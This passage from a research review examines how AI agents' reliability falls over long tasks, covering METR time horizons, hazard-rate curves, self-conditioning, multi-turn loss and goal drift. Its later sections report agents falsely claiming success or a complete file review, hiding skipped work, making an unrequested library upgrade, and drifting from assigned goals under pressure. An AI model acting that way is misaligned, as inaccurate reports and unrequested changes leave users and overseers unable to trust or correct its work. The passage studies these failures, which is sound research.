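| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
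| Over 2 hours | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Partial credit fell by half from the shortest software tasks to the longest, but hardly changed on document tasks. The number of steps probably explains much of this difference. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls from an agent, while a software task that takes a person the same time needs 15 to 25.

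Some models declined far less than others as tasks got longer. DeepSeek V3 fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 80% on the longest, while GLM-4.5 Air fell from 95% to 67%. A buyer who compared the two on short tasks would have seen no meaningful difference. Mistral Nemo, a much smaller model, fell from 54% to 8%.

These are average success rates, so they don't show whether the same task goes differently from run to run. Khanal and colleagues also tried to measure variation by calculating how much success rates differ between tasks over 30 minutes long and dividing that by the same figure for shorter tasks. The ratio was between 2.4 and 2.6 for the four best models and below 1.3 for the rest. The researchers took a high ratio as a sign of ability, reasoning that strong models sometimes succeed at long tasks while weak ones fail at nearly all of them.

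But the ratio follows almost entirely from the average success rates. The variance of pass-or-fail results with a success rate of p is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. GLM-4.5 Air passed 90.7% of the shorter tasks and 72.7% of the longer ones. Those rates alone give a ratio of 2.35, close to the 2.37 that Khanal and colleagues measured. A model whose success rate falls from 91% to 73% will score high on this measure even if it solves exactly the same tasks every time.

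Each run in the study stopped once the agent had taken in 120,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Some failures on long tasks may therefore reflect this limit rather than the agent's ability.

### Is failure random or fixed by the task?

An agent can fail a run because it can't do the task or because it was unlucky. METR's six runs per task can help distinguish between these cases.

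Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of these sets of runs were unanimous, with either all successes or all failures. They estimated that about 60% would be unanimous if an agent's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a person and each run were independent. Even that figure is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given agent. The gap between the two figures suggests that tasks that take people equally long differ a great deal in how hard they are for an agent, and that those differences determine many of the results before the run begins.

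Repeated attempts agree less often near an agent's limit. As described earlier, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were a coin flip, six attempts at a task would all agree only 3% of the time, so even here most tasks had a predictable outcome. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, it would succeed on 50% of single attempts, and its pass^4, the chance that four attempts at a task all succeed, would be 35%. If every task were a coin flip, its pass^4 would be 6%.

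Another measure of inconsistency is how much shorter a task must be for an agent to have an even chance of completing it four times out of four, rather than in a single attempt. Alfredo Merlet Echavarría calculated this from METR's data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports the result as 2.33 times shorter on METR's original suite and 2.39 times shorter on the enlarged one, averaged over models. If that average held for GPT-5, its horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes would fall to about an hour and a half.

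If the task alone determined whether an agent succeeded, an agent that succeeded once would always succeed again, and there would be no drop. If instead all tasks of the same length were equally hard and every run were independent, an agent would have a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row only on tasks where a single run succeeds 84% of the time. On METR's curve, with b between 0.8 and 1, those tasks are five to eight times shorter than the 50% horizon. The measured drop lies between these two extremes, which is consistent with results that are mostly fixed by the task but have a sizeable random part.

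Runs might also agree for reasons unrelated to the task. If METR launches several at once and a server fails, they may all fail. Zhao compared runs from the same batch with runs from different batches and found no clear sign that sharing a batch made runs agree more, although the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

When an agent fails the same tasks every time, as Agent A does, its failures are easier to manage only if those tasks recur. On a new task, the owner has no earlier runs to learn from.

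Six successes in a row are also weak evidence of high reliability. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each run would manage six in a row about three-quarters of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 attempts would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. None of these studies ran any one task close to that many times.

### Will more capable models solve the problem anyway?

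Some people argue that reliability needs no separate study because a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. This is clearly true of an agent that always succeeds, since it is perfectly consistent and can be certain of success every time.

The objection also partly holds before that limit. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². That minimum rises from 0.36 at 80% success to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. METR also expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons. If so, agents should become more dependable on any particular job as models improve, even if nobody works on consistency directly.

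On METR's curve with b at 0.8, the horizon must grow about 55-fold to raise the success rate on tasks of a given length from 80% to 99%. That is nearly six doublings, which would take about two years if the horizon doubles every four months.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that the objection holds at 100% accuracy, but say current agents are far from that, so two agents with the same accuracy can still differ as Agents A and B did. They also expect researchers to keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve, which would keep scores well below 100%.

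That last argument is weaker for someone with a fixed job. A new benchmark doesn't make an airline's refund rules more complicated, so an agent that handles refunds could eventually become good enough that the difference between being able to do the task and doing it every time stops mattering. But people also tend to give more capable agents harder work, which brings the agents back towards the limit of their ability, where their results vary most.

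## Does the chance of failure compound over a long task?

A small chance of error at every step can make failure nearly certain over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, it will complete 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and fewer than 1% of 500-step tasks. Agents' success rates do fall as tasks get longer, but not quite in this pattern, and researchers disagree about what to conclude from the actual pattern about the risk of failure within a single task.

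### The simplest version of the argument

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, popularised this argument at a New York University debate in March 2023, with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. LeCun assumed that every token has some chance, e, of making the answer wrong beyond recovery. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. PPC Land reported that LeCun was still calling these models doomed at a seminar in September 2025.

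If an agent's chance of getting one step right is p, its chance of getting through n steps is p^n. This holds only if p stays the same throughout the task, errors are independent, and the agent never recovers from a mistake.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used these assumptions to work out how many steps, H, a model can complete at a chosen success rate, s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so:

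H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With 99% accuracy per step, the 50% horizon is ln(0.5)/ln(0.99), or about 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy it is about 693.

| Accuracy per step | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps | under 1 step |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

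When accuracy is already high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues drew an optimistic conclusion from the formula, which LeCun had seen as a reason for pessimism. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a single-step test, but it makes tasks ten times longer possible.

They also measured how many steps models could complete in a single reply, using a task in which the model looks up the value of each word in a list and adds up the values. GPT-5 could add 2,176 values with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4, another model from 2025, managed 432. If errors were constant and independent, those results would correspond to about 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step. An ordinary test of single steps would probably show no difference between the two.

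### Which assumptions fail?

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the argument's algebra is correct. The open question is whether real systems make independent errors that they can't recover from, especially when something checks their work. LeCun also called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, which Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. In the same interview, Lex Fridman asked him whether a model might correct itself.

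Recovery is especially important for agents because they see the results of their actions, such as the failed test in the password repair. Suppose an agent makes an error on one step in 100 but repairs nine out of ten errors before they do harm. Only one step in 1,000 then causes a lasting error, so the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693, if we ignore the extra steps that repairs take. The chance of success still falls exponentially, because a fixed share of errors goes unrepaired, but much more slowly.

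Errors also lower the overall success rate less when they cluster on particular tasks, as the best models' errors did in *Humanity's First Exam*. But the success rate can also be lower than constant accuracy would predict. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step often drops as a task goes on, partly because earlier errors make later ones more likely.

The p^n estimate is a useful baseline, but it can be far too pessimistic for an agent that repairs its mistakes and too optimistic for one that gets worse as it works.

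### Does each agent have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea of compounding risk to METR's data. Ord measured progress through a task by the time a person would need to do the same work, instead of by steps, and proposed that agents have a roughly constant hazard, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far. If the hazard is constant, an agent that reaches the hundredth minute of human time is as likely to fail in that minute as it was in the first.

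A constant hazard gives the same curve as radioactive decay:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and h is the 50% horizon, which Ord calls the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

The horizon for any other success rate q is the 50% horizon, h, multiplied by ln(q)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about 1/69. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the horizon about ten times shorter.

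Ord's curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number per model instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Given the same 50% horizon, a constant hazard would put the 80% horizon at 19 minutes, which is within the margin of error. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the two kinds of curve on a collection of mathematical programming problems. Both gave similar rankings of the models and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

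Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering. The web version, Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), adds that if the horizons at all success rates double, the whole curve has stretched to twice its length. With a constant hazard, that means the hazard has halved. So if the 50% and 80% horizons are growing at the same pace, newer models probably have a lower chance of failure at every stage of a task, not just at the beginning or end.

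The half-life model fit people less well. The people METR tested succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so with a constant hazard they would succeed about 0.4% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting mistakes, or that the data might combine people of different abilities.

### The case for falling hazard

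Hamilton (2026) tested Ord's hypothesis with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change during a task. Engineers and medical researchers often use it to describe how long machines or patients last:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale, λ, stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and the shape, k, determines how the hazard changes as the work proceeds. When k is 1, the hazard is constant. When k is above 1, it rises, as it does for a machine part that wears out, and when k is below 1, it falls. With k at 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the length of completed work doubles.

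Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton's explanation was that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while an agent keeps making random errors. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but their k was no closer to the human figure.

These results led Ord to conclude, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), that agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, because a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. Ord was convinced by the fact that k was significantly below 1 for every model, and described the values as clustering around 0.6.

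A falling hazard means that, for a given 50% horizon, agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than the horizon and worse on shorter ones.

### How long is a 99% horizon?

The choice of curve hardly matters near a 50% success rate but makes an enormous difference at 99%. For a Weibull curve, the horizon at success rate q is:

h × (ln(q)/ln(0.5))^(1/k)

METR's corrected estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is 12 hours. For 99% success, the fraction in brackets is 0.0145. If the hazard is constant, the 99% horizon is 0.0145 × 12 hours, or about 10 minutes. If k is 0.6, raising 0.0145 to the power 1/0.6 gives 0.00086, so the 99% horizon is only 37 seconds.

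The table also includes METR's logistic curve with its steepness, b, set to 0.83, so it falls as steeply at 12 hours as the Weibull curve does.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic, b = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 24-hour task | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| 50% horizon | 12 h | 12 h | 12 h |
| 80% horizon | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min | 2 h 16 min |
| 90% horizon | 1 h 49 min | 31 min | 51 min |
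| 99% horizon | 10 min | 37 s | 2 min 50 s |
| 99.9% horizon | 1 min | under 1 s | 10 s |

The Weibull and logistic curves give almost the same success rate for a 24-hour task, but their 99% horizons differ more than fourfold. In an example from Ord, the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one.

### Why the data can't settle it

Across the 14 language models in Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted the results better for seven and the logistic curve for the other seven. In a note on modelling choices, METR (2026) tested how well various curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting, and the Weibull and logistic curves also did about equally well.

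The curves differ most on tasks so easy that agents almost never fail them. On tasks that take a person 37 seconds, the example agent would fail about 0.6 times in 1,000 with a constant hazard, three times with the logistic curve and ten times with the Weibull. METR has only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally fairly independent of one another. METR says that measuring even a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths.

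Rare failures on easy tasks can also distort the rest of the curve. METR showed this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. This lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine but nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours. On a logistic curve, the probability of failing a very easy task is close to zero. When such failures occur, the whole curve has to flatten to fit them, which raises the 50% horizon. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper again.

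An agent might also have a small chance of failing any task, however short. METR tried a curve with a maximum success rate of 99.5%, inspired by research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. With that limit, an agent would have no 99.9% horizon.

All these curves are smooth, which may also be wrong. If difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian found, giving an agent shorter tasks within that range would improve its success rate much less than any curve in the table implies.

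A 99% horizon calculated from a 50% one is therefore an extrapolation, not a measurement. Confirming that an agent is 99% reliable on five-minute jobs requires testing it on several hundred of them. Forecasts of how many years separate 50% from 99% reliability are uncertain for the same reason.

### Easy and hard tasks can imitate falling hazard

Even if it were measured perfectly, METR's curve would not show whether an agent's chance of failing at each step falls as it works through a task. The curve compares different tasks, and some are much harder than others of the same length.

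Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but an agent's half-life is one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. In the first hour, 27% of runs fail. Most runs on the hard tasks fail within a few hours, leaving mainly runs on the easy tasks. In the ninth hour, only 4.5% of the remaining runs fail. The hazard across all runs therefore appears to fall sixfold, even though it stays constant on each task.

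Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao has now shown that any logistic curve with b below 1 could arise whether the hazard within each task is constant, falls or rises. If each task follows a Weibull curve with the same k, that k could be any number from b upwards. Similarly, the k of a fitted Weibull curve is only a lower bound on the k within tasks. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard but varied the difficulty, and the fitted k was 0.53.

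Differences in difficulty between tasks probably explain at least part of Hamilton's figure of about 0.6 for agents, given how often repeated runs of the same task in METR's data have the same outcome. So the figure does not show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. The figure of 0.37 for people has the same problem, and its data also combine people of different skill.

### What repeated runs add

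Running the same task several times helps show whether the risk of failure changes during a task, because the difficulty stays the same. If the hazard (the risk of failure at each moment) is constant, two separate runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task of the same kind, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long run succeeds. If the hazard rises during a task, the long run is less likely to succeed than both short runs are, because its second hour is riskier than a fresh start, and if the hazard falls, the long run is more likely to succeed.

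The same comparison works with four runs. If the hazard is constant, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four runs should be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon. In general, it should be shorter by a factor of 4^(1/k). In METR's data, the factor averaged between 2.3 and 2.4, which gives a k of about 1.6 and points to a rising hazard.

Zhao's analysis of METR's data gave similar results. In the main analyses, k was significantly above 1 for all five leading models on the original suite and for nine out of ten on the enlarged suite. It was not significantly below 1 for any model. But when Zhao used only the enlarged suite's tasks with measured human times, k was not significantly above 1 for any of the ten models. An anonymous paper under review, which Zhao discusses, independently reached a closely related conclusion.

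These calculations apply to risk within a task only if the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption, and it might well be false. In the first hour of an eight-hour software project, an agent may face a much larger body of code than in a one-hour job. A long task might then have a high hazard from the start, and comparing it with shorter tasks would make the hazard seem to rise as the task goes on.

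Results recorded only at the end of each run usually can't show whether short tasks resemble the early stages of long ones. When success rates fall with task length, a single curve that treats each short task as the start of a longer one can generally fit them, even if the early stages of the long tasks went differently.

### Testing the assumption

Zhao therefore designed a task in which every step could be checked. The model gets a starting number and two lists. At each step it multiplies the current number by the next entry in the first list and adds the next entry in the second. If the current number is 3 and the next entries are 2 and 1, the next number is 7. A 24-step problem is the first half of a 48-step problem, so the first 24 correct answers are the same in both.

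In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, attempted 100 problems eight times with 24 steps and eight times with 48. The first 24 steps used the same calculations in both versions. The model got all of them right in 87% of runs (697 of 800) when the problem ended there, but in 72% (573 of 800) when it continued to 48 steps. It did worse with the longer version on 65 of the 100 problems, better on 17 and equally well on 18. Repeats with new problems, some using different settings, gave gaps of 10 to 14 percentage points.

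Zhao then tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on problems of 48 and 96 steps, because 24 steps were too easy for it. Its success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower when they were part of a 96-step problem. It gave no readable answer in 69 of the 800 longer runs, but counting these as correct would still leave a gap of about 23 points.

To find the cause, Zhao gave the models long lists but asked for only half the steps. On Qwen3-8B, the longer lists caused most of the decline, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. On gpt-oss-20b, they caused about half of it, and asking for more steps also seemed to make the early steps harder. The experiment can't show whether the models had trouble finding the right entry in a longer list or made mistakes because they produced more reasoning.

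The hazard did rise within these runs. On the 48-step problems in the first experiment, the share of runs with every step right was about 50 percentage points lower than if the second half had been as reliable as the first. This comparison uses two points in the same runs, so it doesn't depend on the prefix assumption. But calculations based only on final results exaggerated the rise. In one repeat they gave a k of 5.2, compared with 3.6 when Zhao measured it within the runs. METR's data could have a similar bias. If so, the true k within its tasks would be lower than 1.6, and possibly below 1.

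When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a separate problem, starting from the correct intermediate number, its error rate returned to about its level in the first 24 steps of a short problem. Doing this in practice would require knowing that the intermediate result was correct.

These experiments used two small models and one kind of arithmetic problem, with no tools. In these problems, one wrong number usually makes the later ones wrong too, and the model gets no failed test or error message to help it recover. The experiments are good evidence that the prefix assumption can fail, but they can't show how badly it fails on METR's tasks, or whether the hazard rises when a leading agent spends hours on a software project. Zhao proposes testing agents by building tasks of different lengths that begin the same way and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

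## What goes wrong inside a long run?

Long runs fail for several reasons, some of which researchers have tested separately. A model may repeat its earlier mistakes, overlook something in a long record, stick to a wrong guess, lose sight of its goal, or stop too early and report success. Newer models are much better at ignoring earlier mistakes and keeping to a goal under pressure, but they still often stop before finishing the work. Tests from late 2026 found early stopping in some of the best models available.

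### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues used an adding task to count steps in a single reply, and the task also has a version with many turns. In each turn, the model gets one word and has to add that word's value to a running total, then reply with the new total. The model is given the plan and all the facts, so any failure is a failure to carry out simple steps.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller open-weight models, fell to having the correct total less than half the time within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy on each turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that low.

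Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn on whether the model made the right change to its previous total, so an old mistake did not count again. To find the cause, they replaced the model's past replies with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, the largest models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose.

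This effect is called self-conditioning. A language model learns to produce a likely continuation of the text it is given, and after a string of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation. Larger models handled a long history better, but errors in that history still made them more likely to make new ones.

Reasoning before each answer kept Qwen3 models' earlier mistakes from leading to more. At turn 100, the models were about as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Deleting old turns also helped the models that did not reason, but telling them to check their own answers solved only part of the problem.

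Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single reply. In 2025, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with reasoning, while Grok 4 completed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 completed no more than six.

Open-weight models also seem to have improved at simple execution. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had to compute an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depended on the one before. It got the right answer in most of the runs it completed, which requires at least 99.6% accuracy per call if any error ruins the result.

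A single wrong value can still persist for a long time, even if the model makes no new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, a series of records to process and number. At about the hundredth record, Serval changed one of the model's replies so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the correct count came before each later record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

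### Losing track of long inputs

For each of 400 records in Serval's main experiment, the model had to update a count, add two numbers and say whether the record's code had appeared before. It never lost count, and its additions stayed about as accurate throughout. But its risk of a first error in spotting repeated codes rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

The extra errors came from codes the model had last seen 150 or 300 records earlier, and from new codes that it wrongly reported as repeats. It did not get worse at spotting codes it had seen 5 or 40 records earlier. So a long run can become riskier because later steps require the model to find older information among more similar items.

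When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, although its additions were not measurably worse. Inserting a list of the codes seen so far helped the model spot repeats but also made it lose count in every run. The conversation never filled more than 60% of the context window, so an agent can have trouble with a long record well before the window is full.

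Agents have similar trouble on more realistic tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on how agents fail. In one, from 2025, web agents succeeded at 40–50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% when the same tasks came inside a long history of other activity. The agents mostly lost track of the objective or repeated actions that weren't working, even though the information they needed was still in the context window.

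Khanal and colleagues tried to detect when an agent's behaviour breaks down, which they call a meltdown. Their method flags a run when the variety in its last five tool calls rises suddenly. It flagged up to 19% of runs by the strongest open-weight models, a higher rate than for weaker ones. This is a doubtful measure of confusion, because it would miss an agent that keeps repeating one useless call and could flag a capable agent that may have good reasons to switch between tools.

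In 2025, larger models already handled a clean history of 100 short turns well. Keeping track of a software project over hundreds of tool calls is much harder, and Serval's result for one small model does not show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

### Wrong guesses early in a conversation

People often explain what they want a little at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and revealing at most one per turn. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it receives the melting rate will say three hours, and must then abandon that answer for the correct one, which is five hours.

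Across six kinds of task, 15 models scored 39% lower on average when they received the instructions over several messages instead of all at once. They did worse even though they could answer several times during the conversation and any correct attempt counted. When all the pieces were put into one message, the models scored 95% as high as with the original instructions, so the rewording of the instructions explains little of the loss.

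The decline was mostly in consistency. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. The 90th-percentile score, their measure of what a model can do, fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. Models tended to answer too soon, assume missing details and build on their earlier attempts. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others. They wrote longer replies, which gave them more chances to make assumptions.

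Repeating all the information at the end recovered only part of the lost performance. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% when it got the full instruction at the start and 59% when it got the instruction in pieces. Adding a final message that restated everything raised the score to 77%. The model then had everything it needed in one place, so the remaining gap suggests that the earlier conversation itself lowered the score.

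Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test with newer models alongside GPT-4o:

| Model | Points lost when instructions came in pieces |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

The best of these models lose only about a third less than GPT-4o. The figures aren't comparable with those from 2025, because GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original experiment.

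Li and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and asked for the final answer again. On tasks with a pass-or-fail result, this turned 51% of failures into successes but also 15% of successes into failures. Some of those changes would have happened on any rerun. Removing the old replies helped most when the model had to call functions and hurt results when it had to write code, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program are often worth keeping.

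Other 2026 results are also mixed. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real conversations about medical questions, and GPT-5's score fell from 75 to 59 by the third question, although the later questions may have been harder. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that can look up documents and found at least one that did nearly as well over a conversation as with a single message, so the loss is evidently avoidable.

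An agent that gets complete instructions at the start avoids some of this. But it still learns about the job as it goes, for example when it opens a file and finds that the program doesn't work as it had assumed.

### Losing sight of the goal

Goal drift happens when an agent gradually starts to pursue something other than what its instructions say. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in a simulated investment fund. The agent was told to maximise profit, but over 30 steps, news and messages from stakeholders put pressure on it to favour companies with low emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, drifted towards favouring those companies. The newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift.

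The models did less well when they took over a run that had already gone wrong. Menon and colleagues gave each model a record of 30 steps in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its goal, then had that model continue for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Reasoning models resisted better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal. In a longer test that also included a planned change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did so every time.

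This looks a lot like self-conditioning, except that the agent is influenced by a pattern of earlier decisions instead of wrong totals. It matters for agents that continue another agent's work or resume their own after a series of poor decisions.

Some of the apparent drift was probably misunderstanding. Several models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the shares the previous agent had bought. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the instructions explicitly counted money already invested as part of the budget. People who want an agent to undo earlier decisions may need to say so in the instructions.

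### Stopping too early

An agent's run normally ends when the model decides it has finished. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test in which agents keep extending their own code, examined 2,157 final reports to see why the agents stopped. Agents gave a lack of time as the reason in only 3% of the reports. They typically stopped once the public tests, or tests they had written themselves, passed. Many failing runs already contained evidence of the fault, but the agent explained it away or did not act on it.

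Models reported complete success without mentioning any shortcoming at very different rates: 26% for Claude Opus 5.5, 38% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 82% for Grok 4.7. Grok failed 86% of the stages it attempted, so most of its reports of success must have been wrong. Such large differences suggest that developers can reduce this problem through training, although a weaker model also has more failures to misreport.

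In one run, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a software library without being asked. The upgrade changed how the program handled two web requests, and the run failed. In another run, an agent made the same upgrade but passed because it compared the program's behaviour with the original, noticed the difference and undid the change.

Agents also skip work that people explicitly ask them to do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that were asked to review every file in a collection. The agents missed at least one file in 68% of runs. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the missed files. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything.

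Agents also claim success on failed tasks outside software. In *RUIBench* (2026), where coding agents controlled robots, Anthropic's Claude Code ended 82% of its failed attempts by claiming the task was complete, and Codex did so in 71%. The failure was often visible in the camera images, but the agents made most of these claims without looking again. Telling an agent when an individual action had failed made only a small difference, because every action can work while the task as a whole fails.

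Asking the agent to check again may not help either. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real coding sessions, describes a developer who asked for a full check of a feature. The agent reported that all ten parts were complete and working, but when the developer tried the feature, it immediately gave an error because a column was missing from the database.

An agent can also give up without claiming success. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) offered older and smaller models a reward now or twice as much after waiting 20 steps. The agents took the smaller reward in about one run in six. Those that gave up late often said they were tired or bored. These reasons are weak evidence of the real cause, since models told to play a child mostly mentioned temptation, while those playing an older person mostly weighed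 costs and benefits.

### One failed run

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case in which several of these problems combined. The agent had to update a pull request, a proposed change to a shared software project. The pull request was linked to a branch, or separate line of work, in the contributor's own copy of the project.

The agent combined the code correctly and ran 225 tests, all of which passed. It then uploaded the result to a new branch in the main project, where it had no effect on the proposal. The agent reported "Done" after the upload succeeded.

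The decisive error was a wrong assumption about where the work should go. No later step exposed it, because the tests checked only the code and the upload would have succeeded in either place. By the end, the record contained a long series of successes and no error message, so the agent had little reason to reread the request. It would have found the problem if it had opened the pull request and checked whether anything there had changed.

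### How common is each kind of failure?

Albayaydh and colleagues sort the failures in their 27 papers into six groups. The table shows how many papers focused mainly on each. Some papers cover more than one, and another six propose or test a way of classifying failures.

| Main subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Errors in using tools | 6 |
| Decline over long runs and long inputs | 6 |
| Planning under several constraints | 5 |
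| Faults in the tests themselves | 4 |
| Coordination between agents | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 |

These numbers show what researchers have studied, not how often agents fail in each way. For example, stopping too early has no group of its own and appears mainly as a problem for teams of agents, but the 2026 tests suggest that it is common in single agents too.

The review also describes two failures that can occur in short runs but have more chances to do damage in long ones. When a request leaves out a detail that a tool needs, models often invent one instead of asking. An agent may also satisfy each condition of a plan separately but not all of them together. In one test, GPT-4 produced an acceptable travel itinerary only 0.6% of the time. A later reasoning model reached about 10%, and the best system that used outside programs to check its plans reached about 65%.

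Albayaydh and colleagues find the clearest progress in single tool calls, short web tasks and well-specified programming. They drew on papers from 2023 to 2026, so many of the failure rates they report are for models that companies have since replaced.

### Do failures become more random as runs get longer?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models fail in the same way each time or in different ways. They ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, and some of them on software repairs, usually at least 30 times per task. They then divided each model's error into two parts:

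error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the agent's average result, and variance is how much the results differ from run to run. "Incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, for an agent that makes the same mistake every time, to 1, for an agent whose errors cancel out on average.

In software repair, for example, if an agent's code passes a particular test with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the variance is p(1 − p), and the incoherence is therefore p. Code that passes in 27 of 30 runs scores 0.9, and code that passes in three scores 0.1. Incoherence measures how scattered the failures are, so an agent that rarely fails can still have a high score.

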